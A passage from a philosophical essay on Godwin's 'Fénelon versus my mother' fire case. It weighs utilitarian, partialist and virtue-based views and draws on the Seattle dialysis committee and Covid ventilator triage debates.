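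But unlike the commander, a trained officer making a decision, Godwin's admirable son does not stop to decide. Godwin praises him for acting "without pause or hesitation", then says that the gain and the habit must be "seriously considered", but nobody can do both in a burning palace. Parfit thought there was a deeper obstacle. It might be best if parents' love for their children could switch off whenever more lives were at stake elsewhere, but he thought human beings are incapable of such fine-tuning.

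If Parfit is right, the real choice comes years before the fire, when the son and the people who bring him up are forming his character. This changes the arithmetic because the case is so rare. Suppose a person has a one in a million chance of facing it. Being ready to leave one's father for a gain of 1,000 units is then worth only a thousandth of a unit. If this readiness makes ordinary family affection even one per cent less valuable, the loss is 50 units. The gain from saving Fénelon would have to exceed 50 million units to outweigh that. On these figures, someone who cared only about the general good should bring up children who will save their parents.

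Hare recommends choosing principles in roughly this way. He compares people who reject a principle because of some bizarre case to people who refuse to wear seat belts because a belt might trap them in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one. The rarity of the fire case is therefore a strong argument for raising people who would decide it against Godwin, even though he cited that rarity in his own defence.

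The act would still be wrong by the criterion, because for Hare the right act is whatever the archangel would choose. The son whom Godwin hardly blames is in the same position. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, recalls that Bernard Williams once infuriated Hare in a television interview by asking whether he would rescue his own child from a plane crash or two other people's children. The blog answers that utilitarians should rescue the two. Hare's theory allows a more complicated answer, in which the archangel would rescue the two but parents may do better to have a love that leads them to save their own child.

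Hare doesn't think philosophy can tell us when to trust our critical thinking, because that depends on how good each of us is at it. He warns that people under stress easily "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. A son who wants to save his father is strongly tempted to exaggerate the value of his habit and the damage that breaking it would do, and nobody can check either estimate. Someone who dreams of being a hero might underestimate both.

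McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that the intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people must turn to critical thinking very often. This would not have troubled Godwin, who wanted people to consult the criterion frequently. But if checking it so often weakens a son's affection, it also weakens his reason to save his father.

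The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, agreed that people should have fixed habits and strong inhibitions, because nobody can calculate reliably case by case. But he thought that even if a disposition never to betray people is useful, "something else is going on" when we feel that we can't betray someone. The same objection applies to Godwin. He may have found a reason for saving the father, but it is unlikely to be the son's, because a son who cannot bring himself to leave his father is not worried that he will be less useful to his family next year.

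Nagel also complained that Hare chose principles to suit the natural partiality of ordinary people, and so let that partiality override the demands of impartiality. Godwin's argument is open to a similar complaint. Family affection is so valuable partly because most people will do little for others without it. If people worked for strangers as readily as for their own relations, *A* would be smaller and more sons ought to save Fénelon.

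### Passion for an archbishop

The essayist Thomas De Quincey, quoted in Bart Schultz's *The Happiness Philosophers*, called Godwin a "ghoul, or bloodless vampire". Godwin had tried to answer this sort of complaint in 1801. He thought Parr and his allies deceived themselves by supposing that a son who saves his father acts from passion, while a son who saves Fénelon must act from "cool, phlegmatic, arithmetical calculation". Godwin believed that people do great deeds only from passion. He said he would be "a monster" if he saved Fénelon without an ardent love of the man's excellence and a "sublime eagerness" to improve the lives of millions.

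This fits with what Godwin says about blame. A cold rescuer who saves Fénelon does as much good as a passionate one, so his act is just as right, but we have reason to fear what he will do on other days. The son who acts out of love is the opposite case, because he does wrong from a good disposition.

Godwin still has to explain how calculation and passion fit together, because he has just asked the son to weigh an action against a habit. His best answer would be that people should do the weighing in advance, cultivate whichever passions do the most good, and then act on them. This would also partly answer Bernard Williams's later objection to rescuers who stop to calculate. But the son would need a stronger feeling for Fénelon, or for the future readers of *Telemachus*, than his love for his father. A close friend of the archbishop might have such a feeling, but most sons would not, because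 the benefits of a book are so remote. For an ordinary son, then, saving Fénelon would take either an extraordinary love of mankind or the coldness of a monster, which is a large concession that Godwin doesn't seem to notice.

He also misses a point in his own favour. If love of mankind is a passion that people can strengthen by practice, saving Fénelon would exercise that passion while breaking the son's habit of family affection. Suppose that the son's philanthropy is worth 2,000 units and the rescue strengthens it by a tenth. This adds 200 units to the gain, so the son should save Fénelon unless doing so would destroy more than 24 per cent of his family affection, rather than 20 per cent.

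### Brutus, Bonaparte and Timoleon

Godwin decided that an author had been a poor choice of victim for the fire case. He thought he should have supposed that the whole future of Roman freedom depended on the life of Brutus, the founder of the republic, or that only Bonaparte, then First Consul of France, could prevent a return to despotism or anarchy. In either case, he believed, few people would have had "any difficulty in deciding".

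Godwin has moved to examples in which *G* is so large that his new consideration, the son's habit of family affection, makes no difference. Once the gain exceeds the whole value of the habit, it doesn't matter how much of the habit the son would lose. If saving Brutus is worth 100,000 units and family affection is worth 5,000, the son should save Brutus rather than his father, even if he will never love anyone again. The habit can justify saving the father only when the gain is smaller than 5,000, as the gain from a book may well be.

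Godwin has also made the gain easier to picture, since most people can imagine a tyrant's soldiers more vividly than a reader improved by *Telemachus*. But on his own account, that vividness should affect only the motive. If readers find Brutus an easier case merely because they can picture what Rome would lose, their reaction doesn't show that they were wrong about Fénelon.

Bonaparte soon proved a poor choice of example. In the opening pages of the reply, Godwin describes an "auspicious and beneficent genius", who can only be Bonaparte, and declares that hereditary government in France is gone and that her people will probably be free. In 1804 Bonaparte became a hereditary emperor. A son who had let his father burn for the sake of French liberty would have learned within about three years that his forecast was wrong. Godwin had qualified his claim with "upon the assumption" that Bonaparte's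 life was necessary, but a rescuer would not know whether that assumption was true. Britain was also at war with France in 1801, so many of Godwin's readers would have had no difficulty in deciding to leave Bonaparte in the fire.

Godwin had already used Brutus and Timoleon as proof that people really do face such choices. Yet he judges Brutus cautiously, saying only that he "probably did well" to put his sons to death, even though they were guilty and he thought that the liberty of Rome depended on it. Brutus is also weak evidence, because his story is largely legend. Godwin says that even if the stories of Decius and Regulus are fables, he is proud to belong to a species that could imagine them. That may justify his pride, but a fable can't show that people really face such choices.

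Timoleon is a better example. Plutarch writes in *Life of Timoleon* that Timoleon once saved his brother's life in battle. After his brother made himself tyrant, Timoleon went to reason with him, and some days later returned with two companions. The tyrant mocked them and then became furious. In Plutarch's account, Timoleon stepped aside and wept with his head covered while his companions drew their swords and killed his brother, but the historian Diodorus says that Timoleon struck the blow himself. The leading Corinthians admired Timoleon for putting his country before his family, but others called the killing impious. His mother cursed him, and he became despondent.

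Timoleon had days to think, and he took part in a killing, so his choice was quite unlike a rescue from a fire. But his story supports Godwin on passion, since nobody could call Timoleon cold. It also suggests that a man can act against a family tie without ceasing to feel it, which again points to a low value for *s*. The story adds the misery of the person who makes the sacrifice, which Godwin ought to have counted, since he measured actions by pleasure and pain. If saving Fénelon instead of the father gains 1,000 units and the breach does only 500 units of damage to the habit, the son should save Fénelon. If the son would then suffer another 500 units of grief and guilt, beyond the ordinary grief of losing a father, the two rescues are equally good.

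## Whether one life may be ranked above another

Godwin assumes throughout his 1801 writing on habit, blame and passion that saving Fénelon would do more good, and that Fénelon therefore has the better claim to rescue. The mother's presence in the story distracts readers from this assumption, which is easier to see in two altered versions.

In one version of the fire case, both people are strangers to the rescuer, but one is about to write *Telemachus* and the other makes beds. Many people would still hesitate to say that the writer must be saved, and some would rather toss a coin. In the other version, the rescuer's mother is in the fire with a stranger, and the two would enjoy and give equal happiness if they lived. Godwin's rule permits saving the mother, and favours it once he counts the habit of affection. So the original case shocks people only because it combines impartiality with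 a ranking of lives.

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between the two strangers is as impartial as Godwin. Impartiality does not require the rescuer to add up the good that each person will enjoy and produce, or to treat the larger total as the stronger claim. The equal-worth objection is that an impartial rescuer could instead think everyone in a burning building has the same claim to rescue, whatever their talents. Godwin would rarely have seen a reason to toss a coin, because in the later text of the chapter, at the Anarchy Archives, he thinks it "scarcely possible that two men should have an exactly equal claim".

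The objection alone doesn't justify saving the mother, though. A strict impartialist who believed in equal worth would toss a coin between her and Fénelon, giving her only an even chance. To justify giving her more than that, the rescuer needs some reason to favour his own kin.

### Higher faculties

Godwin prefers Archbishop Fénelon to the servant both for his higher faculties and for the benefit he will bring to others. Even if Fénelon would never write another line, the servant had no dependants, and neither would affect anyone else again, Godwin would still have to prefer Fénelon for his faculties alone, as a man capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness".

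This is doubtful even if we only add up how good each person's remaining years would be. Fénelon wrote *Telemachus* in his forties and died at 63, so he had about twenty years ahead of him. A chambermaid of twenty might have had forty. His years would need to be twice as good as hers for the totals to be equal, and Godwin gives no reason to think they were. Refinement is also not the same as happiness. Louis XIV banished Fénelon from court in 1697, and some of Fénelon's servants may well have enjoyed life more than he did.

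The comparison with animals does little to support ranking one person above another. People who think a man's death is worse than a dog's usually think so because a man has plans, attachments to particular people and an idea of his own future. A chambermaid has all of these. She differs from Fénelon in education and perhaps cleverness, and if such differences were enough, a hospital with one bed left should give it to the patient with the better ear for music. It would also have to put people with intellectual disabilities last, whatever their lives were like for them.

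### Godwin's defence of equality

The chapter immediately after the fire case defends human equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godwin argues there that people share one nature, feel the same pleasures and pains, and are equally endowed with the capacity for reason, so birth and rank must not affect how we treat them. He says that his principles of justice depend on this equality. It is hard to reconcile this with his ranking an archbishop above a maid for being further from "a mere animal".

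Lamb answers that Godwin uses two ideas of equality, each of which supports one of his grounds. The first is counting everyone equally, as in the maxim John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The second is equity, or treatment according to merit, which Godwin calls friendly to equality and Lamb traces back at least to Aristotle. On this view, ranking Fénelon above his valet treats them as equals because it applies the same measure to both.

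Equal counting supports the second ground, at least for readers who think equal worth means only equal counting. It can also allow the first. Mill said that equal amounts of happiness count equally "with proper allowance made for kind", so an hour of Fénelon's reading could outweigh an hour of the maid's singing without breaking the maxim.

Equity gives much weaker support to the first ground, because faculties are not merits. A brilliant archbishop may be cruel and a slow-witted servant kind, and equity would then favour the servant. Godwin also believed that experience forms character and that government largely determines people's experience. If the maid's mind is less refined than Fénelon's, that is mostly because somebody taught him Greek and set her to work. *Political Justice* attacks the society that does this, and it seems perverse to leave her in the fire because that society harmed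 her. Godwin could reply that a rescuer has no time to educate her and must choose between people as they are. But this only gives a reason to think she will do less for others, which doesn't make her own life worth less.

Godwin's choice of example makes the ranking look more obvious than it is. He says that few of us would hesitate between the two, but his first readers had learned since childhood to put an archbishop before a servant. Because Fénelon has both rank and merit, we can't tell which one leads readers to choose him so quickly. A fairer test would put an idle archbishop in the burning palace with a servant who was going to write a great book. Rousseau was such a servant when he worked as a footman in Turin at about sixteen. If the house had caught fire, a rescuer who wanted to benefit mankind would probably have saved Rousseau's employer instead.

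### Predicting an unwritten book

The rescuer in Turin would have made a terrible mistake by Godwin's standard, but a reasonable one. At Cambrai, too, the rescuer has to predict the effects of a book that does not yet exist. Fénelon must finish it, it must be published, and people must read it. It must then improve them in a way that no other book would have if he had died.

In the earlier invented figures, Fénelon had 50 units of happiness himself and provided 1,200 units of benefit to others, while the servant's total was 90. Suppose now that the benefit to others depends on all five of these steps, and that each step is uncertain.

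| Number of uncertain steps | Fénelon's value if each step has a 50 per cent chance | Fénelon's value if each step has an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 650 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 350 | 818 |
| 3 | 200 | 664 |
| 4 | 125 | 542 |
| 5 | 88 | 443 |

Fénelon starts with almost fourteen times the servant's value. If each of the five steps has an even chance, his value falls slightly below hers. If each has an 80 per cent chance, his value is still nearly five times hers, so uncertainty doesn't defeat Godwin's verdict in every case. But the verdict now depends on whether the rescuer feels fairly hopeful or merely undecided about each step, and nobody can check that in a burning palace.

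The servant's 90 units are also a guess. If she has one chance in a hundred of doing as much for other people as *Telemachus* did, her total rises to 102. A rescuer who has heard of Fénelon but knows nothing about the servant will probably leave such chances out of the estimate.

The history of Fénelon's *Telemachus* was hard to foresee. Fénelon wrote it for his pupil, the Duke of Burgundy, who was in line for the French throne. If the duke had become king and had learned from the book to avoid wars, he might have saved many thousands of lives, and this would have been the best reason to rescue Fénelon. But the duke died in 1712 without becoming king. A copyist leaked the book, and it reached the public in 1699 without Fénelon's permission.

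Godwin had answered in advance that ignorance excuses a mistake but doesn't make it right. That protects his criterion, because saving Rousseau would still have been the better act. But the rescuer can only estimate each person's worth, and if those estimates are bad enough, choosing by social worth may do no more good than tossing the coin. Godwin's remedy was to inquire carefully into what everyone deserves. A committee in Seattle tried something similar in the 1960s.

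### The Seattle committee

Permanent kidney failure was always fatal until 1960, when Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, invented a tube that allowed a machine to clean a patient's blood repeatedly. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes the dialysis centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962, with three machines and room for about nine patients. Many more people needed treatment, so doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and seven unpaid, anonymous citizens chose among the rest.

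The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) made the committee famous with an article in *Life* magazine. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They weighed each candidate's age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, education and occupation, including "past performance and future potential". Alexander reconstructed one meeting from their memories. They had two places for five candidates, all of whom would die without treatment. The housewife pointed out that, if the aim was service to society, a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader considered which of the candidates' wives, if widowed, would find it easier to remarry. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

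The lawyer had thought about a case very like Godwin's. In theory, he believed that a person's contribution to society should decide the matter, but he was not at all sure that "a great painting or a symphony" would matter more to him than the needs of a woman with six children. Godwin would count both the symphony and the children as effects on others, but he offers no way to compare them. Alexander noticed the same difficulty. The committee could favour the man who would contribute most by living or the man whose death would leave the greatest burden, and these were often different men. She suggested that a prudent candidate should have many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

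David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a 1967 law review article, which Sanford quotes. They thought its members were measuring human worth by the values of the middle-class suburbs. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau never married, had no steady career and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. A committee that looked for family men with good jobs would have turned him away, although his books have probably had more influence than *Telemachus*.

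Godwin could have made this criticism too, because it shows only that the committee was bad at recognising worth. Someone who holds the equal-worth objection would say that even a committee with perfect foresight should not have ranked the candidates. Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that broad discretion might have been justified while dialysis was still experimental. Once it no longer was, they preferred any of the other methods they considered, though they thought none was perfect. They also discussed trials of shipwreck survivors who had killed someone to save the rest. American courts and commentators suggested that drawing lots might be fair, while English courts held that everyone should be rescued or die together. The Seattle committee had discussed drawing straws at its first meeting, and the surgeon told Alexander that he had almost been ready to vote for it.

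Seattle is an imperfect test of Godwin's principle, because the members knew little about the candidates and treated churchgoing partly as a sign that a man could endure the treatment. Money mattered too, since patients were expected to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. But similar preferences appeared in London. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, Stanley Shaldon, who ran an early dialysis programme at the Royal Free Hospital, thought that the most suitable patients had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. People who try to estimate a stranger's value to society seem to end up favouring respectable people.

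The Seattle committee stopped choosing among patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat every suitable one. Many doctors elsewhere still have to choose. In *Bedside rationing and moral distress in nephrologists in sub-Saharan Africa* (2022), more than a third of the kidney specialists surveyed reported choosing which patients would get dialysis.

Official medical ethics now rejects the Seattle approach. Under the American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), doctors should consider how urgently patients need treatment, how likely it is to help, how much it will improve their quality of life and how long the benefit will last, but not their social worth. Godwin gave most weight to effects on other people, whereas these criteria count only the benefit to the patient.

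### Health workers first

In 2009 an ethics committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. Sanford reports that the guidance drew on the outcry over Seattle and rejected any judgment of a person's overall worth to society. But it did not rule out giving health workers priority because of the "multiplier effect", the further lives they would save after they recovered, though it called this idea highly controversial.

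In March 2020 Emanuel, Persad and colleagues recommended in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* that tests, intensive care beds, ventilators and vaccines should go first to front-line health workers and others who kept essential services running. These workers should come first "not because they are somehow more worthy" but because everyone's treatment depended on them. Emanuel and colleagues warned against giving the same priority to the rich, the famous or the politically powerful, and they recommended a lottery between patients with similar prospects of recovery. Under these recommendations, a servant nursing the sick in an epidemic would be treated before an archbishop who was planning a book, as Fénelon is in Godwin's fire case.

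The case for health workers still depends on a prediction, though a shorter one. Suppose that a nurse has a 50 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator and another patient has a 70 per cent chance, and that the nurse would save three more people if she returned to work in time. Treating the nurse saves more lives on average only if her chance of returning in time, once she has survived, is above about 13 per cent. A patient who has been on a ventilator may need months to recover. Emanuel and colleagues admit that the return to work is uncertain, but add that priority also recognises the risks these workers have taken and may discourage absenteeism. The case for giving them priority is stronger for vaccines, which can keep a nurse from having to leave work at all.

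American states differed on how much priority to give health workers when allocating ventilators. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (2020) lists three states that gave them priority in the initial scoring and two that used their occupation only to break ties. Chen, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Who will receive the last ventilator*, oppose the priority altogether. They argue that neither future usefulness nor past sacrifice outweighs the commitment to value each person's life equally, and that patients may lose trust in a hospital that puts its own staff first.

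Another risk is that the exception will keep growing. According to *Systemising triage* (2022), the British Medical Association's guidance covered people who maintain infrastructure, produce medicines or carry out administrative functions. Nearly every job is useful to somebody, so a hospital that starts by favouring people who can treat patients may end up judging people by their usefulness, as Seattle did.

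People in Quebec and Ontario who discussed these rules were moderately willing to favour health workers for the lives they might go on to save, but not out of gratitude, according to *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (2024). Their view is close to Godwin's second ground and to his rejection of gratitude, although he would also have favoured authors.

### The people outside the fire

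The best defence of counting effects on third parties starts from equal worth. Suppose two strangers are drowning beside a ship, and one is the only doctor for fifty passengers who will die without treatment. A rescuer who tosses a coin accepts an even chance of fifty deaths in order to treat the two strangers equally. If every life has equal worth, the passengers' lives should count too.

Choosing the doctor does not mean ranking her life above the other swimmer's, because if she had already treated the passengers, her claim would be no stronger than his. Similarly, if Fénelon had already finished *Telemachus* and sent it to the printer, the benefit to its readers would no longer be a reason to save him. The only reasons left would be his higher faculties and whatever else he might do.

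Suppose the finished manuscript is in the fire, no other copy exists, and the rescuer can carry out either the manuscript or both Fénelon and the servant. On the invented figures, the manuscript is worth 1,200 units and the two people together are worth 140, so Godwin's rule requires the rescuer to save the manuscript and leave them both to die. Most people would find this appalling, even if they agreed about the doctor. The passengers on the ship stand to lose their lives, just as the other swimmer does, but no reader of *Telemachus* would lose anything comparable to what the servant loses.

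This suggests a narrower rule: a rescuer may count effects on other people only when those people stand to lose something about as serious as death. The rule covers the doctor, and it covers the nurse if she is likely enough to recover in time. It would cover Fénelon only if his book could be expected to prevent deaths, for example by teaching a king to avoid wars. A utilitarian can reply that we do let many small benefits outweigh lives. Governments build fast roads to save people a few minutes, knowing that some will die on them. The reply has force, but each road user bears only a small risk and most also benefit from the road, whereas the servant faces certain death for a book she may not be able to read.

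Lavazza and Garasic (2022), in *What if some patients are more "important" than others?*, consider modern versions of Fénelon, asking what a full hospital should do if Franklin Roosevelt, Marie Curie or Albert Einstein needed a ventilator and did not qualify under the usual rules. They think many people would want such patients saved, for the sake of everyone who would benefit. But they see no reliable way to compare a philosopher with a basketball champion, and they conclude that only a pure consequentialist could justify taking a ventilator from someone else. They propose instead that a patient should be free to make an informed choice to give up a ventilator for an important person.

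Godwin said it would be "a breach of justice" for the valet to put himself before Fénelon. Lavazza and Garasic treat the valet's sacrifice as a gift that nobody may demand, rather than a duty. Their proposal respects the valet more because he makes the choice. But it does not entirely avoid the problem of rank, since the people most likely to offer their places may be those who have always been told that they matter less.

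## Whether the word "my" can justify a preference

A rescuer who believes that all lives have equal worth might toss a coin to choose between his mother and Fénelon, but almost everyone would save their mother because she is their mother. Godwin denied that this was a reason to prefer her, but his two best-known remarks on the subject prove less than he thought.

Godwin points out that a relative may be a bad person. Suppose we agree that a son may leave a malicious, lying father in the fire. This shows that something can outweigh, or perhaps cancel, a father's claim, but not that fathers have no claim. Similarly, a promise to help with a burglary binds nobody, but it would be odd to conclude that promises count for nothing. Godwin needed a case in which the two men in the fire are equally decent and would do equal good, but one is the rescuer's father. Almost everyone thinks that the son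 has more reason to save his father. In 1801 Godwin could agree, but only because of the good that filial habits do.

Godwin also asks what magic there is in the pronoun "my", which suggests that a son who uses the word is claiming a privilege for himself. But the son can say that *everyone* may save their own mother. This rule names nobody, and he can accept it even when a stranger leaves *him* in a fire to save her own mother. Philosophers call a judgment universalizable if the person who makes it would apply it to anybody in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) points out that universalizability guarantees a kind of consistency but not equal weight for everybody's interests. It also describes Brad Hooker's distinction between an impartial rule and the impartial application of a rule. A rule that parents must look after their own children is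 partial in content, but a magistrate can enforce it impartially, against his friends as well as his enemies.

The son can give his reason without the word "my". "Jane is William's mother" states the same relationship, and Godwin's angelic spectator can know it as well as William can. The angel has no mother in the palace but could still judge that William ought to go to Jane. To answer this, Godwin would have to show that the relationship doesn't matter, and asking about a pronoun can't show that. Maximilian de Gaynesford, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks much of the modern debate rests on mistaken assumptions about the first person.

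But these gaps don't show that Godwin was wrong. A racist can also offer a universal rule, that everyone should put members of their own race first. A defender of family preference still has to explain why family ties justify a preference when shared race does not.

### Agent-relative reasons

"She is my mother" is an agent-relative reason, whereas "She is in pain" is agent-neutral because it gives everyone who could help the same kind of reason. Godwin claims that only agent-neutral reasons bear on whom we ought to save.

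People who reject this claim may mean that the rescuer is *allowed* to save his mother or that he *has to*. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, separates four positions on this basis. Applied to the fire, they come out roughly like this:

| Position | What the rescuer should do |
|---|---|
| No partiality | Save Fénelon |
| Permissions only | Save either of them |
| Duties only | Save his mother, unless too much is at stake |
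| Permissions and duties | Save his mother, but perhaps choose freely if the servant is only an acquaintance |

Lange thinks most people hold the last of these. The difference between a permission and a duty matters most when the rescuer does what Godwin wants. If he was only permitted to save his mother, he has given up something precious for the public and done nothing wrong, but if he had a duty to save her, he has wronged her.

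Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) defends a permission of this kind. It lets people give their own interests and commitments more weight than an impartial observer would, up to a limit. This is close to the multiplier in the earlier invented figures, where a rescuer could save his mother only if he counted her happiness more than thirty times over. If morality allowed a multiplier of ten, he would still have to save Fénelon. So even a generous permission can lead to Godwin's verdict if the book does enough good.

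A duty to family can also be strong in different ways. Lange says that it may require us to make greater sacrifices, may come before our duties to strangers, and may sometimes justify harming a third person. Only the priority over strangers matters in the fire case. A son needs a much weaker claim to justify rescuing his mother first than to justify pushing a stranger into the flames to reach her.

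### Monro on seeing people as they are

The philosopher D. H. Monro revived the fire case in a 1950 article, "Archbishop Fénelon versus My Mother", and reused the title for a chapter of his 1953 book on Godwin. *The Godwin Legend*, a review of the book, gives an idea of his sympathetic interpretation. Godwin thought that relying on social conventions hides people from us and stops us seeing the individual case, and this was part of his complaint against government. Singer and colleagues credit Monro with noticing the significance of the subtitle of *Caleb Williams*, *Things as They Are*.

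On this interpretation, a son can use the label "my father" instead of considering what the man is like. This reading makes good sense of Godwin's remark about the fool and the profligate. For example, a son who excuses his father's cruelty to the servants because "he is my father" hasn't considered what his father does.

But Monro's interpretation doesn't help Godwin much in the fire case. The rescuer has known his mother all his life, and probably knows Fénelon only as a famous archbishop. If labels keep us from seeing people as they are, "archbishop" is a worse obstacle than "my mother". The interpretation therefore gives the rescuer a reason to consider both people carefully, but doesn't settle whom he should save. It also leaves Godwin's stronger claim undefended, because a son can see his mother exactly as she is and still think it matters that she is his.

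### One thought too many

Bernard Williams took an example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to make him toss a coin, but still looked for a justification for saving his wife. He suggested that the accident was random enough to be fair, so a private person could prefer someone he loved.

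In his 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams objected to the search for a justification. He wrote that a man who thinks both that this is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife has had "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

Williams gave a further reason why such attachments matter. According to the encyclopedia, he thought that some commitments, which he called ground projects, are so much a part of a person that someone who gave them up might have no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. If impartial morality requires people to give up what makes them care about anything, it destroys their reason for obeying it. Burke had made a similar point about the little platoon, though he was concerned with society rather than the individual.

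On Williams's view, the son goes straight to his mother. Godwin anticipated this in his 1801 pamphlet, where he admires a son who acts without pause or hesitation but says that the act may still be wrong. Williams describes the thoughts we would want a husband to have, but it doesn't follow that a husband who has them acts rightly. Michael Stocker's 1976 example has the same limitation. A friend visits you in hospital, and you are delighted until you realise that he came only out of duty. His motive disappoints you, but he was still right to come.

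Fried's example is also easier than Godwin's, because only the stranger's own life and the grief of those who love him depend on his survival. Many people who would favor the wife in Fried's example would hesitate if the stranger were a doctor whom fifty passengers needed. Williams doesn't say when a husband ought to have a second thought. The stranger may also have a wife, who would want the rescuer to consider saving her husband instead.

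The argument about ground projects is stronger, because it concerns reasons and not just thoughts. But it depends on how much the relationship matters to the rescuer. A son who has drifted away from his mother could leave her in the fire without losing his reason to live, so Williams's argument would give him little reason to prefer her. Most people think she still has a claim on him.

### Virtues and relationships

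John Cottingham was blunter than Williams. He wrote in a 1986 article that a parent who leaves his child to burn, because someone else in the building is likely to do more for the general welfare, is "a moral leper", not a hero. Cottingham's example involves a child, which Godwin's never did. This makes his verdict easier to accept, since a small child depends on its parents in a way that few mothers depend on their grown sons.

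Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, associates with Aristotle a justification of partiality based on the virtues. On this view, people need certain dispositions of character to develop as human beings, including those involved in friendship and self-esteem. These dispositions are partial by nature; nobody, for instance, can be a friend to everyone equally.

The Aristotelian view resembles Godwin's defence of the filial habit but leads to a different verdict. Godwin values the habit for the good it does, so a rescuer may break it when that does more good. For an Aristotelian, the right act is roughly what a person of good character would do, and a good son would save his mother. To apply this test, though, we must already know what a good son is like. Godwin admired Timoleon, but the Corinthians disagreed about whether helping to kill his brother showed virtue or impiety, and we can't use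 Aristotle's theory to decide which of them were right.

Other philosophers look for the reason in the relationship itself. In *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, Um states the difficulty they face. If each person is equally valuable, why should a close relationship permit or even direct us to treat one of them better?

In his later work, Scheffler answers that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons. A woman who says she values her friendship with Anne, but sees no more reason to help Anne than to help anyone else, doesn't really value it. He concludes that a morality that rejected partiality altogether would conflict with "our nature as valuing creatures". Niko Kolodny similarly holds that relationships have final value, which doesn't depend on what else they produce, and that this value gives us special obligations to the people we share them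 with.

This gives the mother a claim that doesn't depend on her usefulness or on the good her son's affection will do for other people. But Scheffler's premise is about what people *see* as reasons. Members of a criminal gang also value their loyalty to each other and see it as a reason to lie to the police. We need some independent test of which relationships deserve to be valued. The racist's rule raised the same question, and Kolodny has written about it at length.

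These accounts may also misidentify William's reason. If he runs into a burning palace, he is presumably thinking about Jane, not about the value of his relationship with her. Keller's *Partiality* (2013) therefore locates the reason in facts about Jane. On his view the relationship is an "enabler", a background condition that lets her needs count as special reasons for William without itself being the source of those reasons.

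Keller agrees with Godwin that what matters is the individual and not the word "my". Godwin would ask why Jane's needs should have more force for William than the equal needs of a stranger. Keller appeals largely to how we experience our reasons when we act for people we love. Metapsychology's *Partiality*, a hostile review of the book, complains that he uses this experience as a trump card against every objection. The complaint is fair in the fire case, because Godwin knew how a son feels about his mother but denied that the feeling settles what the son should do.

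Diane Jeske offers the least explanation of all. She holds that being close to someone is itself a reason to care for them, and that nothing deeper explains it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review of her earlier book, sums this up as "no how or why about it". Every theory has to stop somewhere, even if stopping here may look like giving up. Godwin gives no deeper reason why happiness matters.

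In her recent book, *The scope and limits of partiality*, Jeske (2024) argues that intimacy does give us fundamental reasons, but that this alone doesn't justify the way we favour our families and friends. In her view, we also have fundamental reasons to care for people in need, whether or not we know them. So showing that "my" gives us a reason to prefer someone doesn't show that the reason is strong enough to justify the preference.

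Jeske's argument has more effect on ordinary life than on the fire case. In the fire, the mother and Fénelon are in equal need, so closeness can settle the choice in the mother's favour. The readers of *Telemachus* are not in need in anything like the same sense. But when a family spends money on a holiday, its own members have little need of it, and strangers may be dying for lack of it. Someone who accepted both of Jeske's reasons could easily save her mother from the fire and still think that she spends far too much on her family.

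### People with nobody to save them

Relationship-based duties disadvantage people outside the relationship. Lange illustrates this with a society of three people. If two of them become close, they gain a rewarding friendship and a duty to help each other first. The third person may have lost nothing he was entitled to, but he goes without whenever the other two can't help everybody.

A common reply is that friends owe each other more without owing a third person any less than before. This works when there is enough help for everyone, but in the fire only one person can be rescued, so owing more to the mother means leaving the archbishop. As a Catholic priest, Fénelon had no wife or children to rescue him. If everyone rescues relatives first, people without families, who may already be the loneliest, will tend to die first.

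Parfit found a different problem. Suppose two men reach the palace, each with his mother inside. Each can improve his own mother's chance of escape by 30 percentage points or the other mother's by 50.

| What the two sons do | Improvement in each mother's chance |
|---|---|
| Each helps his own mother | 30 points |
| Each helps the other's mother | 50 points |

Each son does more for his own mother by going to her, whatever the other son does. But if both do this, both mothers have a worse chance than if the sons had ignored the family tie. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising for cases like this. The sons could solve the problem by agreeing to rescue each other's mothers, and their love for their own mothers would give them good reason to do so. A lone rescuer choosing between his mother and Fénelon has nobody to make such an agreement with, so the problem weakens the general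 case for family duties but doesn't settle whom he should save from the fire.

### Impartial rules for partial people

Brian Barry thought that both sides were often arguing about different things. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* explains the distinction he drew in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). First-order impartiality applies to everyday choices, such as how to spend an evening, while second-order impartiality applies to assessing the rules and institutions that everybody lives under. A rule that lets people choose their own friends can pass the second-order test even though nobody chooses friends impartially.

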